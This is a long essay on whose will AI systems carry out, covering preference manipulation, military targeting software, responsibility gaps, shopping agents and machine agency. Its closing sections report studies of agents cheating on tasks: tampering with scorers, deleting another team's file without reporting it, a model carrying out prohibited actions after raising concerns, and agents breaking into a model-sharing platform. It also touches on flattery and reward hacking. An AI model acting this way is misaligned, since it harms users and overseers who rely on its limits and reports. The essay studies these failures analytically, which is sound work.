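A writing experiment gives some reason to doubt that people are simply unaware when AI reshapes what they mean to say. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that writers chose AI-assisted versions of their political opinions even though they objected to many of the distortions. In a second study, 669 writers had to acknowledge a warning before they edited the AI's paragraph and again before they chose a version. Some warnings said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. Writers still endorsed the AI's text as reflecting their views. Perhaps they chose to accept some exaggeration in return for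 clearer prose. But people who know that AI often exaggerates may still not notice where it has exaggerated their own views.

People sometimes notice a machine steering them and resist. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a month-long study of 22 adults talking to a chatbot called Day, one participant wanted to start the topics herself "instead of always talking in ['Day's'] way". Half of the participants tested what the chatbot could do. People probably notice more easily that a chatbot keeps changing the subject than that their own opinions have moved over a year.

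### Systems that change what people want

Many AI safety researchers aim to build systems that do what people intend. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that this isn't enough, because it treats people's intentions as if the system had no effect on them. A system that is rewarded for satisfying people can give them what they want, or it can lead them to want something easier to provide. It can do the latter without deceiving anyone or seeking power, just by learning which recommendations people end up happy with.

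An invented example shows how far a system can reshape someone's tastes without favoring any particular direction. A film app starts with one thriller and one comedy on a woman's record. It chooses each suggestion at random, with the chance of each kind equal to its share of the record. She watches whatever it suggests, each film is added to the record, and she grows to like what she watches. If the first two suggestions happen to be thrillers, the third is three times as likely to be a thriller as a comedy. After 99 suggestions, every number of thrillers from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that at least 90 of the films were of the same kind. By then the app suits her very well, and she would say so, but she might have been just as pleased with the opposite mix if the first few suggestions had been different.

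Mitelut and colleagues report similar drift in simulations of simple learning agents, where people's goals could change drastically even when the AI's influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than the other influences on them. They therefore want designers to make preserving human agency a separate goal and to penalise systems for reducing it.

They go further and claim that systems built to satisfy intentions will inevitably deplete agency. This seems too strong, since whether that happens depends on how designers measure success. If they score an assistant against what its user wrote down in March, it can't raise its score by changing her mind in June. But it would then ignore her when she changed her mind for good reasons. They also think AI systems, not humans, must increasingly judge which interactions preserve agency, but people who left that to a machine would be offloading an important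 judgement.

### Guidance and manipulation

To penalise bad influence, designers need to distinguish it from good influence. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) considers several ways to do this and finds that none works well enough to build into a very capable AI.

One proposal compares what a person wants after talking to the AI with what she would have wanted if it had done nothing. But any true and useful fact can also change what someone wants. Another is based on what she would conclude after unlimited time to reflect. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but doesn't know how to train an AI to care about it, and wonders whether a person might go mad with that much time. A third would have the AI provide information without caring what she ends up wanting. This is closer to what people usually mean by honest advice,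 but nobody explains a difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it, and what people understand affects what they want.

Byrnes traces the difficulty to how people think about free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will and say Bob manipulated Ahmed. Every desire has causes, including hunger and upbringing, but this way of thinking treats a person's will as if it had none. The better someone can predict another person, the harder it is to say which influences leave that person free. People also choose their word for influence to suit their feelings, so those who are good at influencing others tend to call it inspiration or leadership.

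This is a serious obstacle for an engineer who needs a definition that a superhuman system can't get around, but it matters less for judging ordinary cases. We don't need a theory of free will to see what was wrong with Bob's lie, because Ahmed would have objected if he had known. A reasonable, if imperfect, test is whether the person would still accept an influence if she knew how it worked. It helps to ask her beforehand, since someone who has been thoroughly brainwashed will be glad of it afterwards.

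Teachers and friends also change what people want, often on purpose. A boy who meets a good chemistry teacher at 14 may want a different life at 18, and hardly anyone would say she replaced his will. So a machine that shapes people's intentions can't be objectionable for that reason alone.

A machine's influence could still differ from a person's in important ways. The boy hears several views, because he has other teachers and has friends who think chemistry is dull. But millions of people use the same few chatbots, and according to the belief-offloading article, one update can move many of their beliefs in the same direction. Training may also reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering one. A chatbot that agreed with everything might get better ratings, even though people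 would eventually tire of a friend who did the same. None of this is unique to machines, since advertisers and cult leaders have worked in similar ways.

### Evidence that doesn't rely on asking

Researchers can study replacement without asking people how a choice felt, for example by comparing what people choose with what a system chooses for them. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) did this with more than 10,000 choices of films, books and podcasts by 348 people. Some of the AI agents also had a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history. Using agents made the choices less distinctive and less varied. An agent that picks less distinctive films than its user would isn't reproducing her choices, although she may be content with its picks.

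People could also record their decisions before they consult an assistant, so that nobody has to rely on their memory of what they wanted. To detect influence that nobody notices, experimenters can vary what the assistant does. Suppose 200 people use the assistant to choose between two savings accounts, and it lists account A first for half and account B first for the rest. If 70 out of 100 in each group take the first account listed, A gets 70 customers in one group and 30 in the other. The order has then determined the choice for about 40 people in every 100, assuming listing an account first never makes anyone less likely to choose it.

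That alone wouldn't show that the assistant had replaced their decisions. If the accounts are equally good, taking the first is a harmless way to choose. The experimenters would need to repeat the test with a clearly displayed £60 fee on whichever account comes first. If most people now take the other one, they were still judging for themselves. If 65 out of 100 still take the first, many of them probably weren't, though the experimenters couldn't say which ones, because a few might have had their own reasons for paying the fee.

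## Whose will is carried out, and who answers for the result?

The same output can extend one party's will and replace another's. For example, if a bank paid for an assistant to list its savings account first, the list carries out the bank's plan to win customers, and it does so by replacing some customers' own decisions about their money.

### The chief and the analysts

This can easily happen in an army. Wood said that targeting software produces its output before any human judgement, in reply to the objection that an intelligence chief using the software is like a commander using an autonomous weapon.

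That is true of the analysts but not of the chief, who chose the parameters before the software produced anything. Suppose he wants to cut off an enemy brigade's ammunition and has the software list every lorry that visited a certain depot at least three times in a week. He has studied the depot and the roads, knows roughly how many lorries to expect, and can change the rule until the list goes out. Twelve analysts then approve whatever appears. The strikes on ammunition lorries carry out his will much as the strikes in D-14 carried out the commander's, although the analysts decided almost nothing.

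Whether the software also replaced the analysts' will depends on their job. If the chief asked them only to check the coordinates, then they, like the warehouse worker with the handheld device, had no decision to give up. If he asked them to examine each lorry and they stopped doing so, they offloaded a decision he had left to them.

In that case the system also carries out the chief's will less faithfully. One of the lorries belongs to a baker who brings the guards their bread. It fits the rule because it made three visits, but the chief set a loose rule because he counted on the analysts to remove the exceptions. The analysts assumed the rule had already excluded anything harmless, so they approved the baker's lorry even though neither they nor the chief had decided to destroy it.

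Wood's reply works better against the chief the objection describes, who wants more strikes or more targets and sets only "some basic parameters". This chief has decided too little for any particular strike to carry out his will, so the software may be replacing everyone's will.

### When software writes the weapon's orders

Software can also advise the person who deploys a weapon. Wood includes "pre-set target lists" among the settings that narrow what an autonomous weapon can do. Suppose a deployer receives a list of 40 radar sites from advisory software and loads it into a weapon that nobody can recall. The weapon can hit only those 40 places, but this tight limit only ensures that the weapon will follow the list, not that anybody decided what should be on it.

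Suppose four of the sites are weather stations. If the deployer had already decided to destroy the radars covering a valley and asked the software to find them, the strikes on the 36 radars carry out her decision, but the strikes on the weather stations don't. If she had no plan until the list arrived, she decided only to follow it, like the patient who chose a decider but not an outcome.

She can make more of the decision herself without examining every site. If she checks 10 entries at random, there is a 30% chance that all 10 are radars and she finds none of the mistakes. If she checks 20, the chance falls to 5%. Either way she has some idea of how far she is relying on the software. She needs that to judge, as the soldier with the grenade did, whether the risk is worth taking.

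Target-selection software and off-the-loop weapons are more dangerous together than apart. When software only advises, a pilot may notice a weather station where the radar should be. When a person chooses a weapon's targets, that person has at least looked at them. But if software picks the targets, an off-the-loop weapon may attack something nobody has looked at. Wood's defence of these weapons depends on having a human in the policy loop, and loading a file hardly puts a person in that loop.

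### Shopping for somebody else

A consumer agent often involves a developer that trains the model, an operator that builds a product on it, and a user. Suppose a woman asks a shopping app to buy her any kettle under £40. The developer has trained the model to refuse some purchases, such as fireworks, and the operator has told it to favour shops that pay commission. The app buys her a £38 kettle from one of those shops, although another shop sells the same kettle for £31.

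The purchase carries out her decision to buy a kettle for less than £40, but the choice of shop carries out the operator's. If she knew about the commissions and didn't care about the £7, she had left the choice of shop open. But if she thought the agent was looking for the lowest price, the operator's preference replaced hers.

By contrast, if the agent refuses her request for fireworks because of the developer's rule, it frustrates her will without replacing it. She still wants the fireworks, knows she doesn't have them, and can buy them herself.

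Website owners can frustrate a user's will in the same way, as Amazon tried to do in November 2025 when it sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop from a user's Amazon account. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent, and that its use broke Amazon's terms of service and federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. Perplexity argued that the agent acts for the user, and compared it to the Safari browser filling in a shopper's address at checkout (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026). Amazon answered that Perplexity itself had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper.

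On 9 March 2026 a district court temporarily barred the Assistant from Amazon's site, reasoning that Amazon had not authorised the access, whatever its customers had permitted. Amazon had relied on a 2016 case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the case allowed a platform to shut out another company even though users had willingly shared their passwords with that company. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that an appeals court paused the order about a week later, before it took effect.

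On 4 August the appeals court threw the order out. The federal law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The Assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site, so Perplexity never communicates with Amazon's servers directly. The judges limited their ruling to the anti-hacking laws and to these facts. They suggested that the result might be different if an agent had more autonomy or a company had more control over its agent.

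Amazon asked the court to reconsider, warning of agents' "rogue actions and unintended consequences" in a filing quoted by MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, relying on contract law and accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). So far the courts have ruled only on whether to bar the Assistant while the case continues.

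The August ruling fits the idea that a user can act through an agent, but the judges were deciding who had entered a computer system, not whose will the agent carried out. Their answer depended partly on how the signals reached Amazon. If the Assistant ran on Perplexity's servers and contacted Amazon from there, Perplexity might have been the one accessing the site, but the Assistant would still have carried out the decision of a user who asked for a kettle and got it.

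Even if Amazon is right about its terms of service, the agent may still be acting for its user, because people can carry out their will in places where the owner doesn't want them. Amazon did argue that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for users, but the judges found the evidence weak and abstract. Amazon has since complained that agents bypass its personalised pages. Those pages aren't neutral either, since Amazon decides what to put on them and profits from what people buy.

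Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before it filed the new complaint. Constantin reports that shoppers saw a message saying that unauthorised agents violate conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon is treating customers a little like Ulysses, by putting their earlier agreement ahead of what they want now. But Ulysses knew what he was asking his crew to do, and few shoppers can have been thinking about AI agents when they accepted Amazon's conditions.

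If the agent is the user's tool, the user may also have to answer for what it does. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring its hacking claims against Perplexity's users. The judges had also worried that Amazon's reading of the law might expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

### Is anybody responsible?

It is sometimes hard to find anyone who should answer for what a machine did. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn from experience create such cases, because people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can predict and control. Suppose a delivery robot learns on the job to take a short cut through a playground, and it knocks over a child. Its makers never programmed the short cut and its owner couldn't have predicted it, so by this argument neither is responsible.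 Matthias thought society would have to accept such gaps or give up the machines, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army about the risk, and they can't predict what a machine that makes its own choices will do. The officer who sent it didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow thought that fighting justly requires someone to be answerable for the deaths, so he concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong.

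Wood denies that the machine chooses anything. If only people make choices, the choice to examine is the officer's decision to send the aircraft. An officer who controls a weapon carelessly still controls it, as does a man who fires blindly into the air. If a weapon's effects are too unpredictable, Wood thinks the problem is probably that soldiers can't limit them as the law of war requires, not that nobody controls the weapon.

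If Wood is right about machines, this is a good answer to Sparrow but a weaker one to Matthias, because Wood's argument sets aside the systems that worried Matthias, which keep learning after release. Wood suggests that armies probably shouldn't use weapons that keep learning. That would avoid the responsibility gap in war, but not in civilian cases like the child in the playground.

Some hard cases also involve no carelessness. The commander whose weapon destroyed the tank crews after they surrendered had set sensible limits, and perhaps nobody could have expected the surrender. A soldier who knowingly shot those crews would have committed a war crime, but when the weapon kills them, it may be that nobody has. It could be an accident, like a shell landing just as somebody raises a white flag. But the army chose a weapon that, unlike a shell, would keep attacking for an hour with nobody there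 to see the flag. People can be responsible for that choice without being guilty of killing prisoners.

Wood had already discussed responsibility in a 2024 exchange with the philosopher Isaac Taylor. Taylor had asked whether a group could be responsible when no individual was, and concluded that group responsibility would only slightly narrow the responsibility gap. Wood (2024) replied that one or more people will almost always be "ultimately and obviously responsible" for deploying a weapon and for everything that follows. Taylor's *Responsibility for What?* (2024) is a short response to Wood.

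Wood's claim is much easier to accept for the decision to deploy than for everything that follows. The commander should explain why the crews died and set a shorter time limit next time, but that doesn't mean she deserves blame for a death she couldn't have foreseen. The phrase "one or more people" also leaves open how to divide the responsibility. Nobody decided to destroy the baker's lorry, but the chief may be to blame for failing to check how his analysts worked, and the analysts for not looking.

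### Devices that change who can be blamed

An analyst could reply that after two years of approving the software's labels, she can no longer judge a photograph for herself. If so, the software has affected whether she is fit to be held responsible. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) examine this possibility in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*. They say that a moral agent must be able to choose freely and to work out from moral reasons what she ought to do, and must be motivated and able to act on her conclusion. They then imagine six people who gain or lose one of these abilities by using an AI device. The devices are hypothetical, though much of the technology for them exists.

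| Ability | Somebody who gains it | Somebody who loses it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing freely | Mari wears a shirt that helps her control her impulses | Reko's assistant plans his days until his choices no longer seem to be his |
| Working out what one ought to do | Riku wears a helmet that detects other people's emotions, which he can't read | Jari's memory aid gives him false memories, and he reasons from them |
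| Acting on the conclusion | Lisa's "motivation pump" raises her mood when depression stops her from acting | Sari relies on a "moral enhancer" until she lacks the motivation to do right |

The helmet gives Riku a new responsibility as well as a new ability. Once he is used to wearing it, people can fairly blame him for failing to notice that he has upset a friend, which they couldn't before he had it. But if the helmet misreads a friend's distress as amusement, he again can't fairly be blamed, at least until he learns that it makes such mistakes.

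Reko is less to blame for the choices his assistant makes for him, but he did install it. Telakivi and colleagues think it matters whether people in his position chose to use the device and knew the risks. Similarly, a driver too drunk to judge distances is still to blame for drinking before he drove. The analyst has a better excuse if her army required her to use the software and never warned her about the risks. Some of the blame then belongs to the people who gave her the job.

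The article treats Riku's helmet as part of the agent but Reko's assistant as something outside him that suppresses his agency. The reason given is that the abilities that make someone a moral agent belong to the agent, so a device that supplies them does too. One weakness of this argument is that a helmet that worked on Monday and misled Riku on Tuesday would be part of him on one day and not on the next. We can still judge blame without deciding where Riku ends and the helmet begins, by asking what he was able to notice and whether he had reason to distrust the helmet.

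### Will, control and blame

A result can express one person's will when a second person controlled the system and a third is to blame. Suppose a farmer decides to remove the hedge at the end of her field. She hires a contractor, who programs a cutting robot, sets its path and stands beside it with a stop button. A surveyor who never visited the field has certified that the hedge is hers, but it belongs to her neighbour.

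The farmer decided that the hedge should go, so its loss expresses her will. The contractor controlled the robot. The farmer could have cancelled the job, but she couldn't have switched the robot on. The surveyor is to blame, although he never wanted a hedge cut down and had nothing to do with the robot.

The three claims also come apart in other cases.

| Person and result | Did it express their will? | Did they control the system? | Are they to blame? |
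|---|---|---|---|
| Commander who lawfully attacks tanks in D-14, and a tank she destroys | Yes | Yes, by setting its limits | No |
| Man who fires into the air, and the woman he kills | No | Yes, he controlled the gun | Yes |
| Careful commander, and the crews killed after surrendering | Only her order to destroy the tanks | Yes, until release | No, if she couldn't have foreseen the surrender |
| Analyst who approved the baker's lorry without looking | No | Only by being able to reject the target | Partly |
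| Person who set a machine to "maximize profit", expecting it to lie | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Wood tends to group the three claims together, concluding that when systems extend people's wills, they keep clear lines of control and responsibility and remain "authors of all outcomes". This fits badly with Wood's point that nobody can fully control outcomes. The commander who sends out the anti-tank weapon at night is the author of a bulldozer driver's death in the sense that she caused it and knew she was risking it. But she didn't decide on it, and whether she is to blame depends on how likely the death was, what she stood to gain, and whether she had a safer way to attack.

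The farmer may still have to pay for a new hedge. Courts sometimes make people pay for damage that wasn't their fault, and an army could likewise compensate the families of the tank crews. Compensation wouldn't establish whether anybody had done wrong, which the families might still want to know.

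## Does the distinction hold if the machine pursues aims of its own?

When we asked whose will the cutting expressed, we considered only the farmer, the contractor and the surveyor, because the contractor's robot had no plans for the hedge. If it had, it would have been a candidate too. Wood avoids this complication by assuming that machines have no will. Yet the definition of AI that Wood borrows from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describes the field as building "agents that do the right thing".

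The assumption that a machine has no aims of its own is easy to accept for a thermostat, but harder for an AI agent that spends an afternoon trying one approach after another to reach a goal.

### Why a machine might have no will

A bacterium swims towards food and away from poison to stay alive, a goal nobody gave it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, treat this as the simplest kind of agency and argue that current AI lacks even that, because designers choose what a system will optimise and so its goals are never its own. They add that language models only react to prompts and can't learn from what happens while they run.

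Adults have a more demanding kind of agency. On this account, an autonomous person can set and rank her own goals, choose among worthwhile options, and revise her values after thinking about them. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems can't examine and reject.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reach a similar conclusion about language models. They think an agent sustains itself by its own activity and generates its own norms. In their view, a language model does neither and is only partly the source of its interactions with the world. They call it "a library-that-talks". But they also think that a person working with a language model comes closer to producing intentions jointly with it than anyone did with earlier tools, which only extended what people could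 do. If so, a machine with no will can still help shape what someone decides.

The part of this argument that says agents "only react to prompts" no longer describes them well, because they now work for hours on a single instruction, change their approach when something fails, and keep notes for later. The point about where goals come from doesn't depend on how capable the system is, but it may prove less than it seems to. A sentry whose captain picked the bridge she guards still makes decisions while guarding it, and so do people who grew up under oppression. An agent whose goals all came from training might therefore lack autonomy but still be able to choose.

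### Why it might have one

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, requires less for free will. On his account, something has free will if it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires, has more than one course of action open to it, and controls its actions through those states. His example of control is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. His intention controls the action because he wouldn't raise his arm without that intention, and with the same intention he would still raise it in similar circumstances.

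List tests whether a machine qualifies by asking whether we can explain its behaviour without treating it as something that chooses. We can for a chess computer, because a rule linking each position to the next move is enough to explain its moves. We can for a thermostat too, so List and Wood agree about the office. More complex systems may be different. Suppose an agent leaves one airline's website, checks another and then asks its user whether she could fly on Tuesday. "It was looking for a cheaper flight" explains this behaviour, but a record of several billion calculations probably doesn't.

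List would hold the same view if those calculations were deterministic. He thinks alternatives exist at the level where we describe an agent as choosing, even if only one sequence of events is possible in the circuits, and he says the same about people and their neurons. He also doesn't think that waiting for a prompt rules out free will. He compares a system between prompts to a hibernating animal, whose agency is paused.

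List doesn't claim that any particular system passes his test, and the test has a weakness. If engineers found a simple way to predict an agent's behaviour from its inner workings, the agent might seem to lose its free will without having changed. List could reply that the new method predicts the behaviour but doesn't explain it as well as the agent's goals do. It would then be hard to say when we need to describe an agent as choosing and when that description is only convenient.

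The two sides also mean different things by having a will. Formosa and colleagues require an agent's aims to be its own, while List doesn't ask where the aims came from, so the same agent could pass his test and fail theirs. List's version matters more to somebody who wants to extend their will through a machine, because an agent that really selects among courses of action can select one its user would have rejected, no matter who gave it its goals.

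### Sending somebody who has a will

If an agent met List's conditions, deferring to it would be like deferring to a colleague. The colleague does make a decision, but it isn't the decision of the person who defers.

A machine with its own aims can also extend a person's will, since people have always carried out their plans through sailors, officers and employees. But a delegate with a will of its own has to meet conditions that a thermostat doesn't. Wood has no reason to state them, so the conditions below are reconstructed from ordinary cases.

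A restaurant owner sends her buyer to the harbour for 20 kilos of hake. She tells him to pay no more than £9 a kilo and to buy only from the boats. If he comes back with that hake, the purchase carries out her will, even though he chose the boat and haggled over the price. This is true even if he doesn't care about the restaurant and would rather have spent the morning doing something else.

He does have to be loyal to the task. If most boats are selling hake at £7 and he buys it from his cousin at £8.90, he has kept within every limit she set but used the freedom she left him for a purpose of his own. An ordinary thermostat can't do this because it has no purposes of its own.

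A buyer can be loyal to the woman he buys for and still fail to carry out her decision. Suppose she tells him to buy hake from the boats, but they have none, so to please her he gets it from a wholesaler. He has served her aim, but she decided to buy from the boats, perhaps for a reason he doesn't know. To carry out her decision, he has to respect its limits even when breaking them would help, and ring her when he can't do the job within them. Refusing openly is less of a problem. If he tells her he won't buy from a skipper he suspects of poaching, she may have no hake, but he hasn't replaced her decision with another.

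The buyer's good behaviour must also be robust, which can be tested by adapting List's two conditions for control. The first is that he wouldn't have bought the hake if she hadn't ordered it. The second is that he would still have bought it on her terms if the market had been busier or if she had been unable to check the receipts. A thermostat works equally well whether or not anybody is watching, but a disloyal buyer may behave well only while she is there, so she can't find out what he does alone by going with him. Anyone who releases an unsupervised machine with aims of its own would have to know that its good behaviour is robust in this way, as well as that it has the competence Wood requires.

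### Agents that leave their limits

A deployer can tell that an agent has broken its limits without knowing whether it has a will. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. The rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

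Faisal describes three things that counted as cheating: tampering with whatever scored the agent's work, reaching the goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. The hake buyer could do the same by adjusting the scales, by making up the 20 kilos with ice, or by going to the wholesaler. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. Even if nobody had told it to leave that file alone, a person who asked for more space would hardly have wanted it to do this.

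These rates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but also sells private ones to AI developers.

An average also doesn't show whether a model cheats only on certain jobs, which a deployer needs to know. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated once in every 25 runs of every scenario. A deployer could keep the first model away from the kind of job where it cheats, much as a careful commander keeps a tank-hunting weapon away from farmland, but she couldn't do this with the second because it might cheat on any job.

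Even the lowest rate could matter to somebody who uses agents heavily. An agent with a 0.8% chance of cheating on each job, independently of the others, would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 jobs. But everyday jobs may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than the test scenarios.

Some departures may be partly the deployer's fault, because she never made the limit clear. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% when the instructions listed what was forbidden and warned that cheating meant failure. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and stricter wording made cheating more common in four models.

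The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating only if it falls outside the set scope or breaks an explicit rule, so the cheating is harder to blame on vague instructions. AISI treats its cheating rates as minimums because its automated monitor may miss some cases. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out anyway.

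On List's account, we could say that this model knew the rule and chose to break it if no simpler explanation worked. Formosa and colleagues would probably call it an imitation of choosing. Either way, the agent went past a limit someone had set, so what it did beyond that limit didn't carry out that person's will.

These cases don't fit either of Wood's categories. The person who wanted more space in the file store made her own decision and didn't defer to the agent about which files to delete, so she didn't offload her will, but tried to extend it and failed. If she learned what the agent had done and accepted it just because the agent had done it, she would then be offloading that decision.

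Whether the agent has aims does affect what she should do next. Closing one loophole might be enough if the deletion came from a simple fault. But if the agent was pursuing something, such as a high score, it might find another way to get it.

### Learning after release

Wood excludes systems that keep learning after release. This exclusion follows from the assumption that humans have ultimate control of the program, which a footnote calls "crucial".

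The anti-tank weapon in D-14 can illustrate why. Suppose it revises its model of a tank after every strike. The first three tanks it finds are parked under trees, and by two o'clock it treats anything large under a tree as a tank, including a combine harvester. The commander understood the weapon when she released it at one o'clock. An hour later it is still flying, but it is following a rule that she didn't set and could not have foreseen, so she is no longer competent to use it.

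But learning can't be objectionable in itself. The hake buyer learns every week which skippers overcharge, and he carries out the owner's decisions better as a result. Wood's smarter thermostat learns too, yet Wood counts it as under control. However much it learns, it can only heat or cool one office. It would be more accurate to exclude only systems whose learning can produce results outside the range the deployer foresaw. For a weapon that learns what to attack, this gives the same answer as Wood's rule.

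General-purpose agents are harder to classify. A developer may fix the underlying model before release, so in one sense the agent has stopped learning, but it can still save notes and build tools as it works. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses the term "mis-evolution" for what can go wrong when agents expand their own memory and tools. For example, an agent allowed to edit anything in the accounts folder for one job might save a note saying so and rely on it a month later, when the permission no longer applies. The agent is then following a different policy even though the model hasn't changed.

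### Can anyone foresee what a general-purpose agent will do?

Wood's deployers can foresee the range of results more easily than an AI agent's user can, because a drone with one grenade can do only a few things. An agent with a browser, an inbox and a payment card can do most of what its user could do at a desk. If she tells it to "sort out my finances", it may cancel her home insurance to save £20 a month. She knew that it would try to save her money, but that gave her only a very rough idea of the possible results.

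She can tighten the range, as a commander does. She could give the agent a card with a £300 limit, let it read her bank statements but not log in to her accounts, and stop it from sending emails. These limits work regardless of what the agent has learned or whether it has aims, provided it can't get round them. A software agent is less certain to stay within its limits than a drone is to stay within the range of its battery. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organisation METR examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

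*Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, by Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model sorted them and labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and only 6.0% as reward hacking (gaming the measure of success). It rated 3.4% as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents fail because they leave out the jobs that went well. But if the labels are roughly right, users complain much more often about overeager agents, like the buyer who went to the wholesaler, than about reward hackers, like the agent that adjusts the scales.

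A user can learn to expect overeagerness and set limits against it. She may then foresee the results well enough to meet Wood's condition when the kind of job is familiar and the permissions are narrow, but probably not when the permissions are broad and the goal is vague.

What she has learned may also stop being true when the company behind her agent changes the model. Gray Swan's rates were 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen, two Google models released within a week of each other. If her app switched from Neon to Hydrogen, the agent might be more than twice as likely to cheat, even with the same instructions and permissions.
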